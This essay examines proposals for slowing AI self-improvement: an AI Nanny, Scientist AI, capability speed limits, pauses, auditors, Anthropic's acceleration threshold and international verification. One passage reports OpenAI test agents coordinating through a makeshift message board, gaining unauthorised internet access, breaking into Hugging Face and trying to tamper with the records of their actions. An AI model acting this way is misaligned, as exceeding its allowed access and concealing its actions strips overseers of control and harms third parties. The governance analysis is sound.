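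In the 2012 essay *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considers whether people should build one powerful AI to hold back all the others. The system would be somewhat more intelligent than people and have access to surveillance and robots around the world. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals and against rapidly modifying its own intelligence. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

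The AI Nanny would slow all AI self-improvement, including its own, but its inhibition against improving itself "rapidly" needs a numerical limit. An AI that improved itself by 1% a month would be only 3.3 times as capable after ten years, but about 24 billion times as capable after 200 years. Its designers would also struggle to check its inhibitions, because nobody can identify them by inspecting a neural network's weights. If the inhibitions failed, the AI would already control the systems people needed to stop it. Even if they worked, people would live under worldwide surveillance.

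Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different restriction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world instead of acting in it, and would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities for its answers. People could also use it to supervise AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if that chance was too high.

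A Scientist AI would be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but a tool that people use for AI research can still speed up self-improvement. Suppose a company tests 100 ideas for training a better model, and five work. If a Scientist AI could narrow the list to 20 without losing any of those five, the company could make the same progress with a fifth of the experiments and use the freed chips to test more ideas. Its developers could make it refuse questions about AI research, but much of that research consists of statistics, programming and chip design, which people also ask about for other reasons.

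Bengio and colleagues want the system to speed up science, including research on AI safety. Their proposal does more to address the danger of an AI with its own goals directing the self-improvement loop than the danger of the loop running too fast. Inspectors could check fairly easily whether a system has permission to run code or send messages, but it would be harder to check whether training has given it goals. A company that gave up agents would lose the work they do, which is one reason tools tend to become agents.

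A third restriction is to require human approval. In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed a red line that no AI should improve itself or another AI without human approval and help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. When AI at Anthropic does research with only high-level supervision, a person still approves the result, so the company could say it respects the red line even if that person does not understand the work.

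### Speed limits

Ord suggests that laws, industry standards or company policies could limit how much capability rises each month. Chan and colleagues also propose a "speed limit" in a summary of their September 2026 paper for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Regulators would have to choose a scale for measuring capability and a measuring interval to enforce such a limit.

Which improvements a limit restricts depends on how it measures progress. Suppose a test score may rise by at most five percentage points a month. An AI whose success rate on one-hour tasks rose from 99% to 99.9% would stay within the limit, even though it could now work about ten times as long between mistakes. A limit on training compute is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips and hours. But if software efficiency triples every year, a company that never enlarges its training runs still gains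 the equivalent of three times as much compute each year.

The interval over which a limit measures growth matters because capability rises in steps. A limit of 10% a month and a limit of 214% a year both allow capability to grow about 3.1-fold in a year, but the annual limit allows all of that growth in one day. If the annual limit also resets every January, a company could raise capability almost tenfold within days by releasing one model in late December and another in early January. Measuring growth over the 12 months before any given date would prevent this.

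A 10% monthly limit on improvement could be too strict for companies that train new models infrequently. A company that trains one every six months would break the limit with a 50% improvement, even though growing 10% a month would allow a 77% improvement over the same period. Regulators could let companies save their unused allowance, but after saving for a year, a company could make a threefold improvement all at once.

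Measurement error makes a limit on the rate of progress even harder to enforce over short intervals. METR's analysis of Anthropic's scores is consistent with anything from about 23 to 43 points of progress a year. If the legal limit were 30 points a year, regulators could not tell from a year of data whether Anthropic had broken it. They could instead require companies to prove that they were below the limit, and Anthropic would fail that test. This rule would be safer, but it would sometimes stop companies that had stayed below the limit.

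A speed limit would also give companies a reason to want low test scores, whereas they now benefit from high ones. A company could get low scores by waiting until after the test to train a model in the tested skills. Evaluators would therefore need enough access to find out what a model can do with further training.

### Pauses at set levels

Ord also mentions enforced pauses when AI reaches particular levels of capability. The table shows the effect of a two-month pause after every doubling, assuming all research stops during the pause and resumes at the same pace.

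| Time to double capability | Growth in a year without pauses | Growth in a year with pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 16-fold |

The pauses have little effect when progress is slow and a large effect when it is fast. However quickly AI improved between pauses, its capability could double at most about six times a year. This makes pauses attractive to people who are unsure whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because the rule would delay progress much less if there isn't one.

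The benefit of a pause depends on which work stops. If a company halts large training runs but its agents keep looking for better algorithms, the next doubling will arrive sooner once training resumes. Inspectors can tell from a data centre's power use that it has shut down completely, but it is harder to confirm that it has stopped research while it continues to serve customers.

Ord also wants leading companies to report their generation times, meaning how long each round of improvement takes, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reporting would not slow self-improvement by itself, but it would help regulators decide how often to measure it. Monthly measurements will mostly show no change if a round takes six months, and an annual measurement will combine 52 rounds if each takes a week. Ord also warns that near the boundary between different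 kinds of growth, the outcome depends on differences too small to measure. Regulators who wait for proof of an explosion might therefore not get it in time.

### Inspectors and shutdown options

In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that companies use in their own research or do not specify what companies must measure. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how much research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving and how they oversee the AI. Companies would also report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, which would help economists estimate r.

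The paper's stronger options include independent tests before a company uses a model internally, and auditors who work inside the company, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors already do at power plants. Chan and colleagues think such requirements make most sense for companies whose AI is the best at AI research or exceeds some level of skill at it.

Auditors can improve human control without slowing self-improvement, by helping people notice problems sooner. In the earlier example, people took six months to respond to a problem, including two months to notice it. If capability doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold before they had finished responding. If auditors cut the two months to a week, it would grow 19-fold.

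METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what auditors would need. Brinsa reports that between August and October, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and had no access to them. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, whereas a government auditor would need the power to compel companies to comply.

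METR said that Anthropic's redactions meant the public had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Redaction would matter less if the auditor could act on what it saw, for example by delaying a training run, because the public would not have to reach its own conclusion before action was taken.

Chan and colleagues also want governments and data-centre operators to prepare ways to pause specific AI research workloads. Operators could then stop a dangerous experiment without cutting off the data centre's other users. This has to be set up in advance, because an experiment could finish before anyone works out who may order the pause.

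Another option is to isolate research agents from the internet. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Better isolation is mainly meant to contain such failures, but it might also slow research a little because agents could no longer look things up online.

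These powers also carry risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favoured. Any delay would also postpone benefits such as new medical treatments, so people who are ill now would be among those harmed.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Some companies have set warning levels for themselves. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra sets out its two conditions:

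- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability to advance twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

The first condition depends heavily on the earlier period used for comparison. METR compared a recent rise of about 29 points a year with an earlier one of about 15. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year, the recent rise would be only 1.6 times as fast, and the threshold would be 36 points a year.

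The second condition makes sense as a way to detect feedback, but it is less useful for protecting response time, because people have just as little time to react if a company doubles its pace by buying chips.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found that those models might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold already. Cotra concludes from this assessment that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic was more cautious in the November filing for its share sale, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

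METR published that review on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered. If capability doubled every four months, Anthropic's newest models would by then have been nearly twice as capable as the ones in the review.

The evidence behind Anthropic's judgments has also been thin. For its February report, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that it had not adequately supported its conclusion. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the company as less sure in August that the risk was low, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

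Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a different part of the August report for METR. They also thought the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. That reassurance gets weaker with every new model, and faster if progress accelerates. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact any of it.

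Crossing the acceleration threshold does not automatically stop development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its AI reached the next capability level. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that more flexible responses replaced the all-or-nothing trigger. The current policy relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews, and it leaves Anthropic to decide how to respond to a warning.

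Anthropic (2026) presented the February version of its policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Publishing more information can help outsiders notice a problem. But the policy is voluntary, so it limits self-improvement only if the company chooses to slow down.

FutureSearch notes that Google lists its own thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached" for Gemini 4 Argon. Companies set different thresholds and each measures its own, so this does not show that Google's research has accelerated less than Anthropic's.

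### Lowering the pace or stopping amplification

A measure can slow AI progress without weakening the feedback loop. In Burtsev's basic model, a cap on chips would reduce the amount of research but not change the reproduction number R, so a loop with R above 1 would still amplify itself.

The table applies Burtsev's equation to the earlier example in which R is 2, improvements take six months to feed back into research, and an extra gain doubles in about 16 months.

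| Measure | R | What happens to an extra gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Doubles in 16 months |
| Halve the amount of research | 2 | Doubles in 24 months |
| Double the delay to 12 months | 2 | Doubles in 22 months |
| Block 60% of the feedback from each gain | 0.8 | Halves in about five years |

Only the last measure stops amplification. A company could do this by keeping AI out of some parts of research, or by refusing to build certain AI-made improvements into the next model. But it would then lose most of what AI had contributed, including improvements that made the model safer.

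People who fear that small gains will grow into an explosion need to lower R. But progress can be fast even when R is low, so those who mainly want enough time to respond need to slow the pace itself. A cap on chips could give people time to find out how strong the loop is.

Inspectors could enforce the cap much more easily. They can count chips now, but to estimate R they would need to measure, over several generations of models, how much each model helps to build the next and how much harder research is getting.

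Restraint by one laboratory may not be enough because gains also spread between laboratories. For example, three laboratories might each have an R of 0.8 on their own, meaning that a one-point gain leads to a further 0.8 points at the same laboratory in the next round. If each one-point gain also adds 0.25 points at each of the other two, a one-point gain at all three leads to a gain of 1.3 points at each in the next round, and the gains keep growing.

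In this example, if one laboratory stops completely, each of the other two still gains 1.05 points per round. The extra gain then grows by 5% a round instead of 30%, so the loop slows but continues. If a second laboratory agrees to stop too, the last one falls back to 0.8 points per round and its extra gain shrinks, which ends the loop.

Laboratories could also weaken the network by sharing less. To get below the threshold, the three laboratories would have to cut each transfer from 0.25 to less than 0.1. But they cannot easily stop ideas from spreading when staff change jobs. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check what each laboratory was doing.

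### The problem of competition

The main objection to all these limits is that whoever accepts them may lose to someone who does not. Suppose a company has AI twice as capable as its nearest rival's and agrees to double capability only once a year. A rival that has not agreed to the limit and doubles every six months would catch up in a year and then take the lead. If the rival doubles every three months, it would catch up in four months.

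Explaining why Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

AI companies' fear of losing to each other is a reason for common rules. A national law could remove that fear among American companies by binding them all at once. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent a letter asking the US government for a way to pace AI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mint Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). Anthropic has also said that it would join a coordinated slowdown if its rivals verifiably did the same.

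A limit in only one country would not remove its companies' fear of losing to companies in other countries. In *Pacing the frontier*, a statement listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies call for an international effort to create the technology and rules for controlling how fast AI advances. Chan and colleagues also want governments to fund ways of verifying an agreement before they need one.

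Verification works best for physical things. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Algorithms are much easier to conceal, and as they improve, the physical evidence becomes less useful. If software efficiency tripled every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,200 in four years. An agreement that counted chips would have to tighten its limits regularly or inspect smaller and smaller data centres.

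Inspectors could learn more by examining the research itself, but companies and states have reasons to keep them out. Anthropic redacted METR's report to avoid helping other developers, and that concern would be much stronger with inspectors from a rival state. Inspectors trusted by both sides could see the details and report only whether a company has complied, but each side would then have to accept a verdict it could not check.

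States also have to decide how to respond if someone breaks the agreement. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments make clear in advance whether and how they would deter another country from rapidly expanding automated AI research. They also recommend sharing incident reports and running war games. Without such preparation, a state might threaten or attack a rival it feared was about to gain a decisive lead, even if the rival's progress was slower than it looked.

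The faster AI improves, the more a party can gain by breaking an agreement to limit its development. If inspectors need three months to discover a violation, the violator gets the equivalent of a three-month head start. That is a small advantage if capability doubles every year but a large one if it doubles every month. An agreement that inspectors could enforce at today's pace might therefore fail during an intelligence explosion, unless they also became much faster at detecting violations.
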